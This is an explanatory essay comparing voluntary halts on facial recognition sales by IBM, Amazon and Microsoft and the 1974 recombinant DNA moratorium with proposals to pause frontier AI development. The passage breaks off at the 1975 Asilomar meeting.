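# Voluntary corporate moratoria on profitable technologies as precedents for AI pauses

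## The three cases and the AI pause debate

Companies and scientists have sometimes stopped selling, making or researching a technology before any law required them to. Since 2023, people on several sides of the AI debate have looked to these halts for evidence on whether the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could voluntarily stop or slow down, and whether doing so would help. They cite three cases most often.

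Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each said they would not supply facial recognition software to US police. IBM said it was leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business, Amazon limited its pause to one year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law.

In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont, then the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, announced that it would stop making them. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and scientists had found that they destroy the ozone layer. DuPont planned to phase them out as substitutes came to market. Six months before the announcement, governments had signed a treaty to limit production.

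In July 1974 molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. Most complied, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to work out safety rules.

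Only two of these cases involve companies. The biologists of 1974 worked mostly in universities, on a technique that had no market yet, so nobody lost sales by stopping. The journalist Michael Rogers, who covered the Asilomar meeting, recalled that careers and work in progress were at stake (Rogers (2023), in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*). But risking those is different from losing a product line, and the difference matters because the 1974 halt was the precedent people cited first when they began to argue about pausing AI.

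### What would stop, and who would stop it

"AI pause" covers several very different proposals. Some people want to stop training, the computing-heavy process that gives a model its abilities, so that a more capable model is never created. A halt on release is weaker, since the company still has the model and its own staff can use it. A halt on certain uses or customers is weaker still, because the product stays on the market for everybody else. Of the older cases, the facial recognition announcements mostly resemble a halt on certain uses or customers, while the biologists' halt is closer to a halt on training because it stopped the research itself.

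A newer proposal is to delay using a finished model to help build its successor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model this way, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days and a government power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. A halt on releases alone would not prevent this use, because a company can do research with a model without selling it.

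Pauses also differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause, one company stops work regardless of what its rivals do. For example, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its makers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives no safety incident as the cause.

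In a coordinated pause, several developers halt together, or each halts on condition that the others do. Many people inside the industry think this is the only kind that could last. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask their employers to stop.

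A third possibility is a halt that governments impose on every developer, which is no longer voluntary. Most real proposals mix the three. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) sets out a plan that starts with a step Anthropic takes alone, moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. Amodei concedes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support. He also says that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress, so a supporter of his plan need not support a pause in the stricter sense. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas had already separated unilateral from coordinated restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of abandoned technologies.

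### The letters of 2023 and 1974

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter that made "pause" the common word for such proposals. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside experts were to check compliance. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

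A footnote in the letter lists technologies that society had already paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. The list omits recombinant DNA, but the Future of Life Institute added that comparison nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), when answering whether anyone had done something like this before. It cited the halted experiments and Asilomar, and drew two lessons. The first was that a pause is feasible. The second, aimed at people who feared for progress, was that the Asilomar rules let researchers work safely and biotechnology then advanced enormously.

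The example is good evidence that a voluntary pause has happened before, but a much weaker basis for predicting what AI companies would do. Berg and his colleagues asked for a halt to a kind of work that they did themselves. The 2023 letter asked a very small pool of developers to stop. By the institute's own account, its staff produced the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Some industry executives signed, but petitioning other people's employers is still very different from scientists stopping their own experiments.

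Other writers drew different conclusions from the Asilomar parallel, and some used it to argue against relying on a voluntary pause. Rogers, writing in the Los Angeles Times in June 2023, saw a similar public reaction in both cases, with a fairly specific worry among researchers coming to stand for political, social and even spiritual fears. He thought the Asilomar rules had worked well enough, but he expected AI to be harder because hundreds of private companies do much of the research and are harder to regulate than universities. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* stresses a motive that the institute left out, which is that many of the scientists hoped their self-restraint would keep Congress from legislating. The article uses this to argue for strong public regulation of AI rather than a complete pause. *Novel Technologies and the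 Choices We Make* goes further and treats the biologists' self-restraint as a small part of a longer process in which federal officials and city councils also set rules.

No company paused. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute that organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" between them. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year. In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's anniversary review, Anthony Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. He contrasted this with government action: an executive order from President Biden, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since the European Commission had already proposed the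 AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong, but that this had changed by 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf himself doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the leadership of the company he believes is winning the race. The genetic precedent also returned in October 2026, when the American broadcaster NPR ran *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026). The summary describes the AI slowdown as a collective action problem in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

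### The terms

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from calling every kind of stopping a moratorium. The example of a corner shop that sells energy drinks to schoolchildren is enough to distinguish them.

- A *voluntary moratorium* is a halt to a stated activity that someone adopts without legal compulsion and intends to end on a date or when a condition holds. The shop stops selling the drinks to children until the town council has voted on an age limit.
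- An *exit* is a permanent withdrawal from a line of business, with no stated condition for return. The shop clears the shelf and tells the supplier not to call again.
- A *phase-out* is a gradual end to production, usually while a substitute comes to market. A drinks maker bottles less of the old recipe each month as its caffeine-free version reaches the shops.
- The *scope* of a halt is the set of products, customers and uses that it covers, and those it leaves out. The shop turns away under-sixteens but still serves their parents, and it goes on selling coffee to everyone.
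- The *ending condition* is the date or event that is supposed to end a moratorium. For the shop it is the council's vote.
- *Forgone profit* is what a company would have earned from the stopped activity, less what it earns because it stopped. If the drinks brought in $60 a week, and the shop now makes $45 from fruit juice and from parents who approve, it forgoes $15.
- *Leakage* is the share of the stopped activity that rivals take over. If children used to buy 100 cans a week from the shop and now buy 80 of those at the petrol station, leakage is 80 percent.

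Forgone profit is the term people most often get wrong, usually by counting only lost sales. A company with a substitute ready may lose very little by giving up a large business, and a company that never had many customers for a product loses little by refusing to sell it.

The scope of a pause is harder to define for AI than for canned drinks. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. It also said the pause would not affect most AI research or any system already on the market.

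### Three questions for every case

An AI company considering a pause has to know what it would do with the time and whether the time would be enough. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His company's delay was six weeks. The Future of Life Institute admitted in 2023 that the government measures it wanted would take longer than the six months it was asking for. A halt with a fixed end date can therefore expire before the work is done, while one tied to an event may never end. In September 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and nobody can predict when either will come. The older cases at least show what happened to both kinds of halt in the years after they were announced.

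A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be damaging, visible or difficult. Anyone can look at the shop's shelf to see whether it has kept its promise. A training run happens inside a data centre, so a rival deciding whether to match a pause cannot see whether the pause is real. This is why the 2023 letter asked for a verifiable pause, and why Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. A written policy alone is weak evidence, given that Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026. A promise that forgoes almost no profit is easy to keep, so keeping it is little evidence of how the company would behave when a great deal of money was at stake.

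Whether rivals change their behaviour may decide whether a unilateral AI pause is worth making. As a rough illustration, suppose the leading company is eight weeks ahead of the next one, which keeps its pace. A six-week pause by the leader delays the world's most capable model by six weeks, but a six-month pause delays it by only eight weeks, because by then the rival has built it. If rivals keep their pace, a pause can't delay the frontier by more than the leader's head start, and a pause by any other company doesn't delay it at all. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

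The time a pause gains also depends on how rivals respond. They may slow down too, which is what Anthropic says it wants, and then a short pause by one company could gain more time than its own head start allows. They may also rush to fill the gap, or learn something from the silence. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that fewer papers were appearing, took this as confirmation that fission had grave potential, and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously.

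## Pause, exit and conditional refusal in facial recognition sales since 2020

Facial recognition software reduces a picture of a face to a list of numbers, then compares that list with the lists for other faces to score how alike two faces are. At a passport gate, it makes one comparison, between the traveller and the passport photo. Police mostly want to search one face against many, such as a still from a shop's camera against a county's mugshots. Some related products only find the faces in a picture or guess a person's gender or age, without comparing faces. Companies sell all of these under one name, and much of the later argument over whether IBM, Amazon and Microsoft kept their word is about which of these products and customers each company had given up.

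### Three announcements in four days

On 8 June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (Axios, 2020) reports that the company made the decision over several months and had already told its customers. IBM would "no longer market, sell or update these products", though it would support existing clients as needed. It would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020).

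Krishna named no date or event that would bring the products back, so this was an exit. He also wrote that IBM opposed the use of any vendor's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He did not define "general purpose" or "mass surveillance", and people later argued over both terms when IBM took on new contracts.

Amazon followed on Wednesday with *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is an image and video analysis service that customers rent through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division. The moratorium covered police use of "Amazon's facial recognition technology", but organisations such as Thorn could go on using Rekognition to help rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. Amazon tied the end of the moratorium to a date rather than to the passage of a law.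 It hoped that the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but it did not say what it would do if Congress had passed nothing by June 2021.

In 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told an online Washington Post conference that the company would sell no facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reports that Smith also said Microsoft did not currently supply any of them. The pledge is more accurately called a conditional refusal than a moratorium, because no police department lost a service as a result, although it resembles a moratorium in having an event as its ending condition.

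Of the three companies, only Amazon's halt clearly affected American police. Amazon said in its 2022 proxy statement (the document a company sends shareholders before their annual vote) that it had consulted law enforcement customers in early 2020, a few months before announcing the halt.

### The pressure behind them

George Floyd died on 25 May 2020 after a Minneapolis police officer pressed a knee into his neck for several minutes. The protests that followed drew attention to racial injustice and to the technology that police use. Pisani (2020) notes in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon gave no reason for acting when it did, but the protests are the obvious explanation. They explain IBM's decision less well. Floyd died only two weeks before IBM announced its exit, so if IBM decided over several months, it must have started before his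 death. The protests may have determined when and how publicly IBM made the announcement, in a letter that also proposed police reforms.

Researchers had already been documenting racial bias in these products. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, found that IBM's software made errors on almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, Consumer Reports wrote when IBM withdrew. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later found a similar gap in the August 2018 version of Amazon's Rekognition. In 2019, after that study, a group of researchers called on Amazon to stop selling to law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*.

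Both studies measured how well the software guessed a person's gender, whereas police use it to match faces. In a 2018 test closer to police work, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with mugshots and got 28 false matches, disproportionately for people of colour. Amazon replied on its blog that false matches show the need for good practice, such as "setting a reasonable similarity threshold", meaning the score above which the software reports a match. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also more of the wrong ones. Amazon's reply partly answers the ACLU's test, but it is less reassuring about police use, because a higher threshold only helps if police choose one. Amazon had also not submitted its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that tests such software, so the agency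 had no result that could settle the dispute.

In its statement on Amazon's moratorium, the ACLU (2020) said that it had revealed the company's sales of Rekognition, its facial recognition product, to police in 2018 and had led a coalition against them since then. Khalili's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* reports that Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, told employees in 2018 that he felt positive about Rekognition's value to all customers, including police. Amazon also defended the product to shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement, which lists the police moratorium first among the company's actions to address possible misuse.

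Amazon withstood two years of research and campaigning, then changed course 16 days after Floyd's death and two days after IBM's letter. The dates alone can't show whether the protests or IBM's example mattered more. The earlier campaign probably mattered too, since it had made police use of Rekognition a public issue before the protests began.

### What the companies gave up

Very little money seems to have been at stake. IBM's facial recognition business did not produce significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited in a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Microsoft had no American police customers for the technology.

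Amazon's prices are unusually well documented because the ACLU obtained records from two of its police customers. Vice reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid $400 to upload 305,000 mugshots and then about $6 a month to search them. The office's spokesman told a reporter in 2018 that "we pay literally a couple of dollars a month" (WLRN 2018). Gizmodo Australia puts the county's bill at $6 to $12 a month and reports that the police in Orlando, Florida, paid nothing for technology worth tens of thousands of dollars.

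Nobody outside Amazon knows how many police agencies used Rekognition. But if 1,000 of them had each paid $12 a month, Amazon would have received $144,000 a year from them, a negligible sum for a company with annual sales in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Sales in 2020 may understate what Amazon expected to earn later. A company that gives a product away is usually hoping to build a market. The ACLU said that in messages to the two agencies, Amazon encouraged police to adopt real-time recognition and connect Rekognition to body cameras, which would have greatly increased its use. So Amazon may have given up a promising line of business. Even so, police were a small group of customers for one of the many services AWS sells, whereas a frontier AI developer that stopped training would be holding back its main product.

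### How Amazon's pause became permanent and narrow

Amazon's announcement of 10 June 2020 referred to "police use" of "facial recognition technology" without qualification. Readers took it to mean that American police could not use the software at all, but the contract terms for Rekognition were narrower. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found no mention of the moratorium in a copy of the terms archived on 24 June 2020. Copies from 26 June onwards limit the moratorium to criminal investigations.

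In May 2021, a few weeks before the year was up, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely without explanation. Its 2022 proxy statement again described the moratorium narrowly, as a halt on use of the "face comparison feature" in criminal investigations (Amazon). Section 50.9.1 of the AWS Service Terms dated 11 May 2026 still imposed a moratorium on use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", with an exception for finding or identifying missing persons.

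The clause is narrower than the announcement in four ways:

- **The feature.** It covers only face comparison. Police may still use Rekognition to find guns in a video, for example, or to detect that a face is present.
- **The customer.** It covers "police departments", which the terms do not define. A sheriff's office, a prosecutor, an immigration agency or the FBI might or might not count.
- **The purpose.** It covers criminal investigations. Checking the identity of someone at a border or at the entrance to a building may be something else.
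- **The exemption.** A detective may not compare a robbery suspect's face with a mugshot file, but may run the same search for a missing teenager.

The clause names no country, so it appears to cover a police department in Leeds as well as one in Orlando. Amazon executives maintained in 2024 that the moratorium applied worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

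An Amazon spokesperson said in 2024 that the company had imposed the moratorium in these narrow terms in June 2020, and that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". The archived terms are equally consistent with Amazon's lawyers taking two weeks to write down what executives had always meant and with executives changing their minds during that time. Either way, anyone who read only the blog post would have believed that Amazon had promised more than its contract terms say.

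Section 50.8, just before the moratorium clause, makes it harder to tell which customers the moratorium covers. It sets rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which appears to be the activity the moratorium stops. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match that could affect civil liberties. Agencies must train the staff who use the system and tell the public how they use it. They may not use it for sustained surveillance of a particular person without an independent review, such as a court order, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm.

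There are two plausible reasons for having both sections. Amazon revised its law enforcement terms in early 2020, before the moratorium, and may have left them in place for use after it ended. Or the sections may apply to different customers. Section 50.8 defines a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main purpose is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution", which is wider than "police departments". Under the second explanation, some agencies can use face comparison in criminal investigations if they follow the rules. Section 50.8 also gives an FBI statement as an example of good public disclosure, which raises the question of whether the FBI is one of those agencies.

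### The FBI, British police and the Israeli military

That question came up in January 2024, when FedScoop noticed a new entry in the Justice Department's public list of its AI projects. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of Project Tyr, for which it was customising Rekognition to "review and identify items containing nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". The entry did not mention facial recognition. In 2019, NextGov reported that the FBI had begun a pilot in 2018 that used Rekognition's face matching to search surveillance video.

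Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI had access to face comparison under Project Tyr. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. Computer Weekly then asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether Amazon had restricted which features the FBI could use, and whether local police could get access through the FBI. Amazon repeated its statement and pointed to its terms of service.

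This does not show that the FBI compared faces with Rekognition. A project to find weapons in seized videos would be allowed even if the moratorium covered the FBI. But Amazon did not answer the first of Computer Weekly's questions, though one word would have been enough. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, told FedScoop that supplying Rekognition to the department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future saw a more general problem in companies deciding what their own promises mean.

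The British case involves police more directly. Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, brought a whistleblowing claim after Amazon dismissed him for what it said was poor performance. He alleged that Amazon had broken the moratorium by selling Rekognition to British law enforcement. According to documents from the case, Rekognition was used on the Police National Database's entire collection of millions of mugshots, with police body cameras, and in a young offenders' institution. Forrest also accused Amazon of selling facial recognition indirectly to Russia in breach of American trade law.

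If the mugshot claim were true and the searches served criminal investigations, they would fall squarely within the clause. This accusation is therefore more serious than anything in the FBI story, but the evidence for it is thin. When Biometric Update reported on the case in June 2024, it had not verified the documents, and it thought some of their claims were too broad because they seemed to treat any use of AWS as use of Rekognition. Amazon first stressed that a self-imposed moratorium is not a legal obligation. It later denied outright that it had breached the moratorium, and it also denied the Russian sales. An employment tribunal was due to issue a finding on the dismissal on 14 June 2024 but had not done so when Biometric Update published. That finding would not necessarily settle what British police had used.

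The most recent dispute concerns the Israeli military, a customer that the clause almost certainly does not cover. On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The investigation says the military did this to use Rekognition on the pictures, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Early in the war in Gaza, the military reportedly used the service to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorism.

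The summaries in The Jerusalem Post and in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* describe the military uploading the 3.5 million photographs to run them through Rekognition, and searches that compared photographs taken at checkpoints with military databases. Some later accounts go beyond these summaries and state that the military ran all 3.5 million photographs through Rekognition.

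Even if every detail of the report is right, Amazon probably did not break its moratorium, because an army is not a police department and identifying people at a military checkpoint is not obviously a criminal investigation. Amazon Worker Intifada, a group of current and former employees, criticizes the moratorium itself, arguing that it protects people who face American police but leaves out the FBI, the immigration agency ICE and foreign militaries, according to Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*. The group's petition asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to Israel and to investigate how Israel and ICE use Rekognition. It had 248 signatures from workers when Saunders wrote.

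Amazon's reply to The Guardian also matters for the police moratorium. A spokesperson said that AWS has no "visibility" into the work customers run in its cloud. If that is true of an army, it should also be true of a police department. According to the proxy statement, AWS will suspend or end a customer's access if it determines that the customer is breaking its terms, but without visibility Amazon would have trouble noticing a breach unless someone reported it. Amazon does know who its customers are, and sometimes how they plan to use its services. According to The Guardian, the Israeli military told Amazon in advance that it planned to use Rekognition for facial recognition.

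### IBM's work for the British Home Office

Two months after Krishna's letter, the trade press reported that IBM had signed a £7 million contract with the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration. IBM was to supply the platform through which officers would query police databases, including searches for matches using the Police National Database's own biometric algorithm (Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*). Because somebody else had provided the matching software, the contract is hard to call a breach, but it shows that a company can leave the facial recognition business and still earn money from a system that performs facial recognition.

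A larger contract followed in the summer of 2023, first reported at £65.6 million and later corrected to £54.7 million (about $69 million). It covers biometric matching for immigration control, passports and visas, and police investigations, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. IBM was much closer to the matching itself this time, because it was to take over a matching platform that Fujitsu had built, retire its old algorithms and create new search capabilities (WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's 70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023)).

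Wilding concluded in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM had returned to the market it had abandoned three years earlier. Critics argued that comparing one face against many broke IBM's 2020 commitment. Matt Mahmoudi, who researches AI and human rights at Amnesty International, was particularly concerned about immigration enforcement. IBM answered that its work for the Home Office was "consistent with our 2020 commitment on facial recognition".

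Whether IBM kept its word depends on what "general purpose" means. It did if the phrase means ready-made software that any customer can apply to any task, since that excludes a system built for one government department, but not if it means software that can search for anyone's face in a large database. The narrower first reading fits the letter's wording, but it fits less well with IBM's 2020 statement to The Verge that it would stop developing and researching the technology. Most readers of that statement would not have expected IBM to be building new search capabilities for police and border officials in 2023.

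TechSpot inferred from archived copies that Krishna's post containing the letter disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, but IBM still referred to its 2020 commitment in 2023. IBM has since continued its biometric work in Britain. An April 2025 notice on the government's procurement register, Find a Tender (2025), records a contract worth £5.8 million before tax for IBM to maintain a "biometric system" until March 2028. That term could equally refer to fingerprints or faces.

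### Microsoft's later terms

Microsoft's written policy was stricter than the promise Smith had made in his interview. As of July 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure face recognition services said that they had been "strictly prohibited for use by or for U.S. police departments" since 11 June 2020. The word "for" means that contractors can't run searches on a department's behalf either. Amazon's clause lacks this wording, which leaves room for the kind of indirect access Computer Weekly asked about. Microsoft's rule also applies whatever the purpose of the search, but like Amazon's, it refers to police departments and does not mention federal agencies.

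In 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using facial recognition, and gave existing customers a year to apply and get approval for their particular uses (Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). Microsoft therefore has a stated purpose on file for each customer, although a customer can lie on the application. Amazon, by contrast, says it can't see what its customers do.

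Two years later Microsoft extended its restrictions to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's language models. Some of these models can interpret images, so they were a possible new route to facial recognition. The updated code of conduct banned facial recognition by or for American police. A narrower ban for "any law enforcement globally" covered real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings, Quartz reported.

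According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, Microsoft said in a 2023 report on how it governs AI that it had refused to sell real-time facial recognition to a Californian police department, which wanted it for body and dashboard cameras. This refusal is better evidence of Microsoft's willingness to give up a sale than its pledge is, because the company had no American police customers in 2020.

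### The law that never came

Amazon had some reason for writing in 2020 that Congress appeared ready to act. Democrats had just proposed a broad police reform bill that would have limited federal law enforcement's use of facial recognition and banned its use with police body cameras (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*). The bill did not become law, and Congress has passed no general law on facial recognition since, though members reintroduced a bill for a federal moratorium in September 2026. The 2020 bill's limits were aimed largely at federal officers, but Amazon has never clearly said that its moratorium covers them.

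Microsoft's condition is therefore still unmet after more than six years. It is also partly a matter of judgement, because Smith asked for a national law "grounded in human rights", and Microsoft would presumably decide whether a given law qualified. If Congress passed a weak law, Microsoft could cite Smith's words to defend either resuming sales or continuing to refuse them.

Amazon's halt originally had a fixed end date, but Amazon removed the date and did not replace it with any other condition. The halt is therefore no longer a moratorium in the strict sense, although Amazon still calls it one in its terms. It isn't an exit either, since Amazon has never ruled out selling to police again. It continues for as long as Amazon leaves the clause in its terms.

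Both halts have probably lasted in large part because they cost the companies little. Each year without a law, Microsoft loses only potential sales, and Amazon loses a group of customers who used to pay a few dollars a month. Resuming sales would bring in little money at first and draw a great deal of criticism. The halts had a limited effect on American police because other vendors kept selling to them. Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* reports that Smith had warned in the same interview that the three halts would be less effective if other companies did not follow.

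| Company | Kind of halt | Scope | Ending condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Exit | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software, for all customers | None | Won a Home Office contract for biometric matching in 2023, which it calls consistent with the exit |
| Amazon | One-year moratorium, open-ended since May 2021 | Face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, except to find or identify missing persons | Originally June 2021; none stated since | Still in the AWS terms dated 11 May 2026 |
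| Microsoft | Conditional refusal | Facial recognition by or for US police departments | A national law "grounded in human rights" | Condition unmet; ban still in its documentation in July 2025 |

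## Restraint by a profession in the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium

The molecular biologists who called for a halt in 1974 published a list of the experiments they meant, gave their reasons and asked for a meeting early the next year to decide what should follow. They were clearer from the start than Amazon, whose contract terms turned out to be narrower than the moratorium it had announced two weeks earlier. The biologists had no authority over anyone else's laboratory, but others in their field seem to have complied.

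### The hazard

To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut DNA from two sources and join the pieces. In the early 1970s they learned to cut with an enzyme called EcoRI, which leaves short loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A second enzyme seals the join. To copy the result, they usually attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Whenever the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA too. Many plasmids carry genes for resistance to an antibiotic, so biologists can use the drug to kill every bacterium that failed to take up the plasmid.

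In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course in New York that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that if the altered bacteria escaped and settled in somebody's gut, they might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger, but he suspended the work that winter. By June 1972 Mertz had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid by a new and much easier method. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had put the joined DNA into bacteria, and she answered that she had sterilised it instead.

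Pollack's worry was speculative, but people had already caught SV40 by accident. Some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, had contained the virus, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many of the people vaccinated (Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). When Berg had his staff tested in 1973, all had antibodies, though nobody was ill.

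Berg's private halt did not slow the field. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the new method to join two bacterial plasmids, and in March 1973 they showed that *E. coli* would copy them. Later that year another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with them to put frog DNA into bacteria, and Berg learned of it only afterwards. His laboratory had lost its lead by pausing alone, and he was upset that others got the credit for being first to clone a gene.

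Boyer described the plasmid work at a conference in June 1973. Alarmed members of the audience got the conference chairs to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee. Time's *Doomsday* reported that biologists were by then asking for plasmids for their own projects, and that some planned the kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up. Berg told the magazine he was "really shocked."

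### What the committee asked for

The letter appeared on 26 July 1974 in Science, and also in Nature and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Eleven people signed it, among them Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

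- building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked (with an exception for combinations of resistance that already existed in nature)
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself

The letter's signatories asked only that colleagues weigh their plans carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, because many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that also occur in tumour viruses. Much research could therefore continue. A biologist could have repeated Morrow's frog experiment in August 1974 without going against the letter, even though that experiment had helped to prompt the moratorium, as Yi shows.

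The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

The condition for ending the moratorium was loose. Scientists should wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, but the letter did not specify who would judge that. The request for an international meeting early in 1975 gave the halt a practical end. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Watson had suggested the meeting partly to limit the delay.

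### Seven months or nearly two years

About 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists soon struggled to rank risks that nobody could measure. On the last evening, the lawyers warned them that they could be personally liable if an accident hurt someone. The organisers wrote a statement late that night, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning.

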